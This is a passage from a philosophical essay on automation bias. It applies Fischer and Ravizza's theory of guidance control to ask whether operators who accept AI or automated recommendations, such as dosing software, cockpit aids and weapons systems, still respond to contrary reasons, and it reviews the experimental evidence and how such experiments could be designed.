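# Automation bias and whether an operator still responds to reasons when an AI system recommends

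## Guidance control and receptivity to reasons

Automated systems now advise people on many decisions, such as which scans need a second look, which benefit claims to refuse, and what dose of a drug to give. Often a person (the operator) has the final say and accepts or rejects what the system (the recommender) recommends. Because the operator could have rejected the recommendation, employers and courts tend to hold the operator responsible for what follows. But psychologists have documented automation bias, which is relying on a machine's cues instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Whether an operator with that bias still controls the decision depends partly on experimental findings and partly on what control is. Philosophers of moral responsibility have a detailed theory of control.

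Suppose dosing software recommends that a hospital pharmacist approve a painkiller dose calculated from a patient's recorded weight of 40 kilograms. The same screen shows that the patient is four years old. A nurse had entered the weight in pounds. Very few four-year-olds weigh 40 kilograms, so the age is a contrary reason, meaning a fact available to the operator that counts against the recommendation. The pharmacist approves the dose, which is more than twice what the child should get.

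In one sense she plainly controlled the outcome, since she pressed the button and another button for rejecting the dose was next to it. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a causal contribution of that sort may amount to very little. Their example is someone whose whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. To explain what is missing in that case, they use the theory from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*.

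Fischer and Ravizza use "guidance control" for the kind of control that responsibility requires. As Todd and Tognazzini (2008) formulate it in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, an agent has guidance control over an action if and only if the action issues from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. The two conditions are therefore responsiveness to reasons and ownership. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) uses "mechanism" to mean roughly the "way" in which an action comes about. His standard example is practical reasoning, and habit or the acceptance of advice could be others. Fischer also sets a separate knowledge condition for responsibility, and someone can be responsible for an act without deserving blame for it.

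### Why the actual mechanism matters

Fischer argues that responsibility does not require the power to do otherwise, which he calls regulative control. On his view, the pharmacist could be responsible even if she failed the obvious test of control, which is whether she could have done otherwise. In one of his examples, a driver steers a car to the right, unaware that a fault in the steering would have sent it along exactly the same path if the driver had tried to turn another way. The driver never tries to, so the fault never comes into play. The driver guides the car just as a driver with sound steering would, although the car could not have gone left.

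A defender of regulative control can answer that this driver could still have decided or tried to turn left. In a 1969 paper, Harry Frankfurt devised cases meant to remove even that ability. An intervener is ready to manipulate the agent's brain at the first inclination to choose differently, but never has to, because the agent chooses as the intervener wishes anyway. The agent still seems responsible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on compatibilism shows, these cases are also a problem for any theory that ties responsibility to reasons, because with the intervener present, the agent would do the same thing however good the reasons against it. Fischer's solution was to test the mechanism instead of the agent. One sets the intervener aside and considers what the process that actually produced the action would have produced had the reasons been different. These alternative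 scenarios are only evidence about the process, so nobody needs to have had the power to bring them about.

Two cases show why responsibility is better judged by how a person came to act than by whether they could have done otherwise. John Locke imagined a man in a room that, unknown to him, is locked. He considers leaving and decides to stay for his own reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help, knows he could give it without serious risk, and still does not go out. If his phobia makes going out impossible, neither man can leave, yet Locke's man is responsible for staying and the agoraphobic, it seems, is not. Their shared inability to leave cannot explain this difference. The lock played no part in the first man's decision, while the phobia kept the second man inside and would have done so despite almost any reason he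 recognised for going out.

The same reasoning applies to the reject button. Suppose a software fault would have logged any rejection as an approval. The pharmacist then could not have stopped the dose, but her responsibility for approving it would be unchanged. The converse matters more in practice. A working reject button shows that she could have stopped the dose, but not whether the process by which she approved it could have registered a reason to reject it.

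### What responsiveness to reasons requires

Fischer and Ravizza divide responsiveness into receptivity, the capacity to recognise the reasons there are, and reactivity, the capacity to choose and act accordingly. A mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive when it is regularly receptive and at least weakly reactive.

Regular receptivity has two clauses in Todd and Tognazzini's statement of it:

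1. There are possible scenarios in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises that reason.
2. Those scenarios make up an understandable pattern of recognition.

The second clause is needed because recognising a single sufficient reason proves little. Todd and Tognazzini imagine someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 and would have recognised a price of $5 million, but not $6 million, as a sufficient reason not to buy. This buyer meets the first clause without understanding what makes a price a reason not to buy.

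Fischer and Ravizza place further demands on the pattern. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) quotes the definition from their 1998 book, which requires that some of the recognised reasons be moral and that the pattern make sense to a third party who understands the agent's values and beliefs. A consistent delusion might meet these conditions, so the pattern must also be grounded in reality. The philosopher Michael McKenna describes the test they propose, in which an imagined interviewer, who is sane and reasonable, confirms that the pattern is not bizarre and that the agent is "in tune" with the world.

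The test for the pharmacist is to keep her way of deciding the same and change the chart, for example by making the patient a newborn, adding an allergy to the drug, or multiplying the dose by ten. If she would have noticed most of these changes and seen why they mattered, her mechanism looks receptive. If a tenfold overdose would have stopped her but a twentyfold one would not, she is in the same position as the ticket buyer. If only the prospect of an audit would have registered with her, and never the harm to a child, she would not meet the moral part of the requirement. Much depends on what counts as the same way of deciding, which is a difficulty for any experiment.

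Weak reactivity is much easier to satisfy. It requires only one possible scenario in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, recognises it, and does otherwise for that reason.

Fischer and Ravizza (1998) argue for this imbalance between receptivity and reactivity in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, the chapter of their book that introduces the moderate standard. They claim that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that if a mechanism can react to any sufficient reason to do otherwise, it can react to all of them. One scenario is therefore enough to establish the capacity. They don't make the same claim about recognizing reasons. A person may recognize a price as a reason but fail to recognize someone's pain as one, so receptivity has to be shown across a range of cases.

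The low bar has awkward results in cases of agoraphobia. The philosopher Alfred Mele described Fred, who has not left his house in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding, but who would run outside if the house were on fire. Weak reactivity requires only one such case. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept that Fred is morally responsible for staying in, though they would not be inclined to blame him, and they distinguish him from someone whose urge is truly irresistible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's agoraphobic is therefore a less clear case than they suggest. They write that his phobia makes going out extremely difficult, but on Fischer and Ravizza's account extreme difficulty does not defeat responsibility unless he is unable to react to any sufficient reason.

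Many critics have found this reactivity requirement too permissive. McKenna proposes a stronger one, which could still be weaker than the receptivity requirement, and Fischer has since written that he could give up the "all of a piece" claim if he had to. Coates and Swenson leave open the threshold for responsibility and add degrees of responsibility above it. They compare two people who each break a promise to collect a friend from the airport, Marcia because she is depressed and Thomas because he would rather watch a film. Both are responsible, since both would have left home for a million dollars. But a person is more responsible the less their situation would have to change for them to act on a sufficient reason, and Thomas's would have had to change much less than Marcia's. The degree of receptivity depends on how intelligible the person's pattern of recognizing reasons is. None of these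 proposals makes the reactivity requirement more demanding than the receptivity requirement. The idea of degrees is useful for operators because their control may well shrink without disappearing.

Unlike the agoraphobic, who sees the reason but cannot act on it, the pharmacist could have acted on hers in a second by pressing the other button. Nothing in the case suggests that she would have hesitated once she recognised the age as a reason, but it is unclear whether she did recognise it, or could have. Reactivity is defined over recognised reasons, so it does not apply to a reason that goes unrecognised. Some operators may see that a recommendation is wrong and follow it anyway from fatigue or fear of a supervisor, and for them reactivity would be the issue. But receptivity has to come first, because the theory demands more of it and because advice from a machine most obviously threatens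 it.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory seems to count an agent as receptive to reasons even when he could not have recognised the reason that mattered. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who recognises everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them but, inexplicably, cannot recognise yours. He slaps you to amuse a friend. His mechanism is receptive across a wide range of cases, and since Fischer and Ravizza do not demand perfection, it seems to meet their standard. Calling his pattern too odd to be understandable does not solve the problem, because he would then also escape responsibility for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognise. Todd and Tognazzini consider the view that an agent who can recognise one reason can recognise any other, at least of the same type, but Tony could be blind to a whole type. They conclude that an adequate account must at least require that the agent be able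 to recognise the sufficient reason actually present.

An operator's control over an approval seems to depend on whether she can respond to reasons against that particular recommendation. A pharmacist might catch allergies, illegible names and duplicate orders all night and still be unable to notice evidence against a dose the software has proposed. Her general alertness would not show that she controlled her approval of that dose.

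### Making the mechanism one's own

A decision-making mechanism can respond to reasons without being the agent's own. Fischer's example is secret manipulation by hypnosis or electronic brain stimulation, which could in principle install a reasons-responsive mechanism. The ownership condition excludes such cases from guidance control. Agents make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which requires certain beliefs about themselves. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's summary, the agent sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may have moral reactions toward her because of those effects, and she bases both beliefs appropriately on her evidence. Fischer and Ravizza treat the condition as historical, meaning that the agent must have taken responsibility for the mechanism in the past.

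A person can own a decision mechanism even if it is a bad one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that if you settle an important matter by tossing a coin, you know that you are relying on a random procedure, and you cannot blame the coin for the result. A pharmacist who decides at the start of her shift to approve whatever the software proposes is in much the same position. It is harder to say what she owns if she drifts into approving everything over months while believing that she checks each order.

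### From persons to persons with machines

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended Fischer and Ravizza's theory from individual minds to people who act through machines, with autonomous weapons as the main case. Diplomats and campaigners had been asking for "meaningful human control" over such weapons without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account has two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, matches tracking to Fischer and Ravizza's reasons-responsiveness condition and tracing to their ownership condition.

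Tracking requires that the decision-making system respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. It must therefore also respond to the facts those reasons depend on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error, but someone later noticed that it was relying on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. The dosing software has a similar fault because its output depends on the number in a field, which is the patient's weight on most nights but not all.

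Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to meet two conditions. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In that case, no one meets both conditions. The same could easily happen in a hospital if the vendor knows that the software never compares weight with age, but the pharmacist knows only that she will answer for the dose.

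Meaningful human control in this sense is a property of a whole arrangement. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, include drivers, policy makers and traffic regulations in the system they assess, and count people who never operate a vehicle among its controllers. Such a system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators, and hardly those of its operator. It could therefore be under meaningful human control while the operator lacks guidance control over the decision she signs. Evidence that the hospital as a whole responds to reasons would not establish that the pharmacist does.

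The extension also rests on a step that Fischer and Ravizza did not take. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat autonomous systems as part of the decision-making mechanisms through which people act, citing philosophers of mind who argue that thinking can extend beyond the brain. If this view is accepted, the process that approved the overdose may have included the software as well as the pharmacist. There are then two separate questions about her: whether she is still receptive to contrary reasons once a recommendation is on the screen, and whose mechanism decides the dose if the process runs partly through a machine.

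## Automation bias, complacency and the two kinds of error

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aircraft cockpits, where computers had taken over much of the navigation, the fuel calculations and the search for faults. Many later researchers use the definition in *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, which covers the errors people make when they use automated cues as a substitute for "vigilant information seeking and processing". A cue can be an alarm, a recommended action, or the absence of any alarm. The bias lies in how the operator reaches a decision. It shows only when the cue is wrong, because an operator who relies entirely on the system's recommendations will be right whenever they are.

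### Commission, omission and complacency

The pharmacist who approved a dose for a four-year-old weighing 40 kilograms made a commission error, because she followed a wrong recommendation despite available information that contradicted it. If the chart had instead listed an allergy to the drug, and she had approved the order because the software didn't flag it, she would have made an omission error, in which operators fail to act on a problem because the system did not alert them to it.

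Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, link the two errors to a distinction drawn by the psychologist Joachim Meyer. Compliance means acting because a warning sounds, and reliance means taking no action because none does. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors. The same person can be low in compliance and high in reliance. For example, a nurse worn down by false alarms may ignore most alerts and still assume that all is well when no alarm sounds.

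Complacency means monitoring an automated system, over a period of time, less closely than its imperfect reliability warrants. Researchers measure it by comparing how many of the system's failures people detect with how many problems they detect when monitoring by hand. Complacent operators tend to make omission errors, but an omission error does not prove complacency.

Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-ray images that specialists read to screen for breast cancer. The software made some specialists more likely to miss some cancers, including specialists who said they distrusted it. They suggest that a specialist might search less of the image, or might treat the absence of a mark as evidence of health, which the designers never intended. A specialist who would have called back a borderline patient for more tests when working alone might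 now wait to see whether the software marks the image. False marks could also take up time needed for the search, even for a specialist who gave the software no credence. Alberdi and colleagues also report an objection from Neville Moray, another researcher in the field, that attributing errors to "complacency" blames operators for what are often faults in the tool.

Some mistakes that people make while using a machine are not caused by it. Pharmacists also misread labels when the software is switched off, so researchers need to know how often people make an error unaided before attributing it to the recommender. People also make mistakes when the machine is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), the ship's Aegis weapons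 system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending.

Following wrong advice is not automation bias either if nothing available counted against the advice. If the nurse had mistyped the child's weight as 19 kilograms instead of 16, the pharmacist would have had no reason to doubt the dose, and she would have been justified in relying on the advice even though it turned out badly. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) count reliance as automation bias only if contrary evidence was present. On their view, if two pilots followed the same wrong navigation instruction but only one had instrument readings that conflicted with it, only that pilot can be biased.

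The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system err discount or override its advice, even though it performs better than they do. Parasuraman and Riley had already distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it when it would help). An operator who rejects good recommendations without good reason is no more responsive to reasons than one who accepts bad recommendations, so a low rate of agreement with the system does not show that the operator is in control.

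### The founding experiments

The most quoted figures come from *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992). Crews in a flight simulator dealt with an engine fire using either paper or electronic checklists. One electronic version sensed the state of the aircraft and ticked off items automatically. It advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit indicators contradicted this advice. Among crews using the automated checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using paper.

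Mosier, Palmer and Degani concluded that crews gather less information when they read the state of the aircraft from the checklist instead of from the aircraft itself, or when they perform the steps from memory. Any way of making the procedure more automatic, with or without a computer, seemed to discourage crews from checking the aircraft.

The groups were probably very small. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes a comparison of two electronic checklists and a paper one with twelve airline crews, apparently the same simulation. If it was, and the groups were equal, each had four crews, so 75% and 25% correspond to three crews and one. If the checklist had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in four. The experiment suggests a hypothesis but is not strong evidence for it.

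In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested for automation bias in pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed silently, and they made omission errors on 55% of these occasions. The alerting display also gave a false warning of an engine fire. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire. None of these indicators appeared, yet virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message alone is not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other indicators it would be safer to leave the engine running.

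These pilots clearly knew what counts as a reason against shutting down an engine. It may have mattered that the reason in this case was the absence of other signs of fire. Nothing on the panel directly contradicted the warning, so a pilot had to look for those signs to discover that they were missing.

67% of the pilots remembered supporting signs that had not been there. Perhaps the warning made them see what they expected to see, or perhaps they filled in a justification later, when the researchers asked them to explain their decisions. A questionnaire can't show which happened. Either way, an operator's sincere report that she checked before deciding is weak evidence that she did, which is a problem for any hospital or court that relies on such reports.

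Measuring how much of the 55% was ordinary inattention required a group flying unaided. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick supplied that comparison in 1999, using 80 students. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the design. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also pressed buttons when they passed marked points on a map and when any of four gauges entered a red zone. For half of the students, a monitoring aid announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Over 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction six times. Skitka told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate. At the end, they all remembered that the gauges were accurate.

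Unaided students missed an average of 0.18 of the six events on which the aid was silent (3%), while aided students missed 2.44 (41%). Because both groups faced identical events, this is good evidence that having the aid caused the difference. Aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions (about 65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Unaided students received no instructions, so there is no baseline for these errors, and some may have been slips that the aided students would have made anyway.

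Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. The aid was right on 88, so the aided students did about as well as someone who always obeyed it. Whether their reliance on the aid counts as a bias depends on the theory of bias. Jovchevski and colleagues describe one view on which biases are neutral shortcuts for coping with uncertainty, and another on which a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine standard. Relying on the aid helped the students overall, but it also led them to disregard gauges that they knew to be infallible. Their good average does not settle the question about control, because guidance control concerns a particular decision. A student who obeyed a false instruction had a decisive reason on the screen not to obey it, whatever the aid's record.

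The standard evidence on complacency comes from an older study, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), in which 40 people flew a simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that it missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were detecting far fewer of the routine's failures than people with variable reliability. The constant-reliability group's mean detection rate was 33%, though individuals differed widely.

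When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently under every pattern of reliability. So the participants could evidently see the failures, and what changed was how they divided their attention. Automation bias can also occur without divided attention. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found the bias in single tasks, such as reading scans for cancer and interpreting heart traces.

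In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested how advice about aircraft icing affected pilots' responses. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis can lead a pilot to make matters worse. Accurate advice improved pilots' handling of the ice, but they did worse with inaccurate advice than with none. The harm was greatest when the display recommended an action instead of only showing where the ice was. This difference between displays did not replicate, though Jovchevski and colleagues, following a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, still list specific recommendations among the things that tend to increase automation bias. The main finding, that wrong advice can be worse than none, does not depend on the type of display.

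### Why people follow the cue

Skitka and Mosier's explanation is that humans are "cognitive misers" who make decisions in whatever way takes the least thought, and relying on a machine that flags problems takes very little. Parasuraman and colleagues' results fit this, since people failed at monitoring only when they had other work to do. The psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, whom Alberdi and colleagues cite, think operators may even choose to depend on a tool they know is unreliable, to keep their attention for other tasks.

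The effort explanation fits Skitka's students less well than one might expect. Those with the aid reported trying as hard as those without it and finding the tasks as difficult. They also did no better on the joystick task, where any spare attention should have gone.

A rival explanation is overtrust, or more trust in a system than its performance warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey treated both automation bias and complacency as effects of it. People seem to start with high expectations of machines. In 2002 experiments by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. They trusted the aid more when they were told why it might make mistakes, even though they had learned that it made twice as many errors as they did. Aviation Today adds that the underlying feeling may be self-doubt. A pilot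 who has not been following events closely may find it easier to believe that he has missed something than that the computer is wrong.

Overtrust, in the simple sense of overestimating the machine's reliability, cannot explain what Skitka found. The aid correctly notified the students of events 94% of the time, but they put the figure at about 81%, so they followed it despite underestimating its reliability. Students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. (Skitka's text describes this correlation the other way round, as though a higher estimate of failures meant more trust.) The correlation fits the overtrust account, but it could also arise because only students who checked the gauges would have caught the aid giving a wrong instruction.

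The two explanations also differ on whether the operator looks at the contrary evidence. Someone who is saving effort never consults it, while someone who overtrusts the machine may consult it and still follow the machine's recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues use this difference to separate weak from strong automation bias.

The remaining explanation is that people share responsibility with the machine as they would with a colleague. People make less effort in groups. They clap less loudly, for instance, when others are clapping too. In Skitka's experiment, the more students agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility", the more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and commission errors (0.66) they tended to make. But they answered this questionnaire at the end, so some may have been excusing mistakes they already suspected. The 1998 study of pilots has a similar weakness.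 Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference.

If people make less effort when they share a task, adding a second person may not help. Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs and found no difference in either kind of error, although the second member of each pair also had arithmetic problems to do. Telling people they must verify every directive did not help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each directive on the screen. Teaching people about commission and omission errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omission errors. More than one of these explanations may be true of the same operator. None of them implies that the operator can no longer understand a contrary reason once she attends to it.

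### When contrary information is accessible

If automation bias requires the operator to have contrary evidence, we need to specify what counts as having it. Jovchevski and colleagues consider requiring that the operator perceives the evidence, that procedures allow her to get it, or that she could infer from it that the machine is wrong. They choose the third standard, and count evidence as accessible if the operator could recognise it as contradicting the cue "with optimal cognitive effort given role-appropriate expertise", but not if the system's design or her workload would make getting it unreasonably burdensome.

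The four-year-old's age passes this test easily, since it was on the same screen as the dose and any pharmacist knows roughly what small children weigh. If it had been in a separate record that took ten minutes to open, with forty orders waiting, it would have been inaccessible in practice. Skitka's gauges also pass. They were on the screen, but the stronger evidence is that students who did the same tasks without the aid noticed 97% of the events it failed to flag. An unaided group working under the same conditions is probably the best check on accessibility that an experiment can include.

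Most accidents have no such group. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdowns as a case of automation bias that the army had built into its procedures. Official guidance made automatic mode the default, so the system would fire unless a person stopped it. Training emphasised "rote drills" over judgment. A researcher whom Kahn and colleagues quote accused the operators of an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". In some of the incidents, the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a track the system had misidentified.

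Such a confirmation looks like a commission error if the operator had an accessible contrary reason. Jovchevski and colleagues, relying on a 2004 paper by the engineer Mary Cummings, write that operators had noticed that some displays were wrong. That was a reason to distrust the system in general, but less clearly a reason to think this particular track was a friendly aircraft. Time was also short. The army's guidance warned that the user has very little time to decide when the system classifies a target as a ballistic missile.

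The training raises a further problem, because "role-appropriate expertise" could mean the expertise the operators had or the expertise their role required. A well-trained operator might have recognised from the same screen that the classification was doubtful, and by that standard the operators may count as biased. But if the standard is what people drilled by rote could have recognised, the evidence may have been inaccessible to them, and the failure is the fault of those who designed the training. Jovchevski and colleagues' wording suggests the more demanding standard, but their exemption for unreasonable costs favours the less demanding one.

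Lavender, a system that the Israeli military has used in Gaza, is a harder case. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the system listed people as potential targets and that analysts often approved them with minimal scrutiny, sometimes spending only seconds on each. Other writers have called this automation bias. The army disputed the report in a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024. The statement said that the army does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that army directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

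Jovchevski and colleagues reject the label of automation bias for these killings, to the extent that the analysts had no reasonable chance to verify a target or to act on what they found. They call the killings wrongful use, or malicious misuse, of a decision-support system. Their argument follows from the definition of automation bias, which is the use of a cue in place of one's own search. A person with no time to search has no search for the cue to replace. With only a few seconds, an analyst would have missed the contrary facts even without the list. The error is then due to the time limit and does not show that the analyst's ability to recognise a reason was impaired.

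This line is hard to draw, because Parasuraman and Manzey also list time pressure among the circumstances that affect how much bias people show. Moderate pressure may lead an operator to rely on the machine when she could still have checked, and only extreme pressure makes checking impossible. Anyone applying the concept to a real case has to find out how long a competent check would have taken and how much time the operator was free to spend on it.

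On that question, the army's defence is worse for the individual analysts than Abraham's report is. If directives required an independent examination and allowed time for it, an analyst who approved a target in seconds skipped a check he could have made, and automation bias is a plausible description. If commanders set a pace that ruled out checking, the term is a poor description of the analysts but may fit the commanders. A commander who trusted the system enough to allow only a few seconds per target, despite having evidence of its errors and time to read it, would be using the machine's output in place of a search he could have made.

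## What a test of receptivity must measure and hold fixed

The experiments on automation bias suggest a quick argument against the operator's control:

1. Operators often follow wrong advice although available evidence contradicts it.
2. A mechanism that was receptive to reasons would recognise that evidence.
3. So the mechanism by which these operators decide is not receptive to reasons.

The evidence supports the first premise fairly well. The students in Skitka's study, for example, followed about 65% of the wrong instructions they received. The argument goes wrong in its second premise, which requires more of a receptive mechanism than Fischer and Ravizza do.

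### From errors to a missing capacity

Receptivity depends on what a mechanism would recognise across a range of possible situations, while an error rate measures how often errors occurred in actual ones. Proofreaders miss misprints every day, but this doesn't show that they can't spell.

Fischer and Ravizza ask about a range of situations because the pattern of recognition across them is evidence about the one reason that mattered. Taylor (2016), in *Remixed Responsibility*, quotes a passage from their 1998 book in which an understandable pattern makes it plausible that the mechanism has the "cognitive power" to recognise the actual incentive to do otherwise. If so, an operator's successes are evidence as much as her failures are, and a 65% failure rate is also a 35% success rate. That same 35% could come from people who can recognise a false instruction but don't always check, or from people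 who occasionally ignore instructions for no reason.

The argument also assumes that anyone who follows bad advice has failed to see what is wrong with it. Suppose the pharmacist notices that the patient is four, thinks the dose looks far too high, and approves it anyway because her manager complained last week about how many orders she holds up. In the data she looks the same as a colleague who never noticed the age, but she did recognise the reason and failed to react to it. Correct responses are also ambiguous, because a pharmacist who rejects the overdose only because the software crashed an hour ago has done the right thing without recognising the child's age as a reason.

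Guidance control concerns one person's control over one decision, but most of the published figures are group averages. The airline pilots' omission rate of 55% would be the same whether every pilot missed slightly more than half of the failures or slightly more than half of the pilots missed all of them and the rest missed none. Skitka's figures suggest that her students differed from one another. If every student had had an independent 65% chance of following each wrong instruction, about 8% would have followed all six, but nearly a quarter did. Either some students were much more prone to follow the aid, or following it once made following it again more likely. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh also found wide differences between individuals.

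Six wrong instructions are too few to classify any one student. A student who followed three of the six might follow anywhere from about 12% to 88% of such instructions over a long series (95% confidence interval).

### Two operators with the same error rate

Even a precise error rate for one person would not be enough to measure receptivity. Two pharmacists, Ines and Paul, might each review 1,000 recommended doses, of which 100 are wrong. If each rejects 60 of the wrong doses and approves the other 40, they make commission errors at the same rate. But Ines might reject only 5% of the 900 correct doses (45), while Paul rejects 60% (540).

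Paul could have got his results by rejecting doses at random, because a dose has a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not he rejects it. When Ines rejects a dose, the chance that it is wrong rises to 57%. Something about the wrong doses therefore affects her decisions, but Paul's figures give no evidence that anything about them affects his.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they respond. In its simplest version, every order raises some degree of doubt, wrong orders raise more of it on average, and the operator rejects an order when her doubt passes a threshold. If doubt follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of order, the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is

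d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of wrong doses rejected, F is the share of right doses rejected, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For Ines, d′ is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9. For Paul it is zero.

Another pharmacist, Vera, tells wrong doses from right ones exactly as well as Ines but is so reluctant to interfere that she rejects only one right dose in a thousand. The model predicts that she will reject only about 12% of the wrong doses, which gives her a commission error rate of about 88%. That is more than twice Paul's rate, although she can tell the doses apart and he apparently can't. Anyone who inferred receptivity from error rates would therefore wrongly rank Paul above Vera. Vera may still be a dangerous pharmacist, but her problem is how much doubt she needs before she acts.

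A good d′ does not establish receptivity either. Suppose the software makes most of its mistakes on orders from one ward, and Ines rejects many of that ward's orders without reading them. Her figures would look good, though she would have no idea what was wrong with any of the doses. Fischer and Ravizza require a pattern of recognised reasons that makes sense, and McKenna's example shows that recognising more reasons contributes little to that. His character Edwina responds to another person's need only if that person is wearing a Yankees cap. Her pattern would be no less perverse if a Beatles song or a smell of garlic also prompted her to respond.

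Paul's score shows only that his rejections are unrelated to the doses. He may recognise every overdose but be rejecting orders at random in protest at the new software.

### What the experiment would have to record

A better experiment would mix right recommendations with wrong ones, and the reasons against the wrong ones would vary in strength and kind but all be accessible to the operator. Some doses might be twice what they should be, others five or ten times. A receptive operator should recognize larger overdoses more often than smaller ones. The experimenter should also report results for allergies, ages and duplicate orders separately, because an operator could score well overall and still be blind to one of them, as Todd and Tognazzini's Tony is blind to one person's pain.

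The experimenter can also keep the reason the same and change what the operator believes. McKenna makes a similar point about testing responsiveness, and credits the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji with suggesting that one could alter the background beliefs a person brings to a given reason. In the pharmacy, the experimenter might tell half of the operators beforehand that nurses type in the weights by hand and sometimes use pounds. If only those operators caught the error, the others would seem to have lacked knowledge, which Fischer treats under a separate condition for responsibility.

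Recording recognition separately from action is harder. Rejecting a dose means a phone call and perhaps an argument, so the pharmacist may approve doses that she doubts. An extra button could let her mark a dose as doubtful before she decides, without having to call or argue with anyone. Doses that she marked and then approved might be failures of reaction, but she may have found them odd without thinking them odd enough to stop, and receptivity means recognising a sufficient reason. She would therefore also have to rate the strength of her doubt. Seeing the button might itself prompt her to doubt, so the experiment would need a comparison group without one. Asking people afterwards avoids that effect but is less reliable because they can misremember, like the pilots who recalled signs of a fire that never appeared.

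Each person would need many trials. If an operator rejects 12 of 20 wrong doses, their underlying rejection rate could still be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. And if the software errs once in a hundred orders, it takes about 2,000 orders to produce 20 wrong doses. Experimenters can save time by making the software err more often, but operators may then stop trusting it and start checking. Parasuraman and colleagues' results suggest that the way people monitor a machine depends on how steadily it performs. A test full of wrong recommendations might therefore measure a way of deciding that the operator never uses at work.

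Finally, the same operators should review comparable orders without advice, to show which errors they would have made anyway. A pharmacist who catches the child's overdose when the software is off has the knowledge and eyesight that the task requires. It is less clear that catching it shows the kind of receptivity that matters for the approval she gave with the software on, because that depends on whether she decides by the same mechanism in both conditions.

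### The same kind of mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza's test holds the kind of mechanism fixed, but they give no general criterion for when two mechanisms are of the same kind. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, acknowledges the "puzzles associated with mechanism-individuation" but does not think they are fatal to the theory. In many everyday cases they hardly matter, because people can tell ordinary reasoning from electronic brain stimulation without a criterion. But the mechanism behind an operator's approval can be described in several ways, and the result of the test depends on which description is used.

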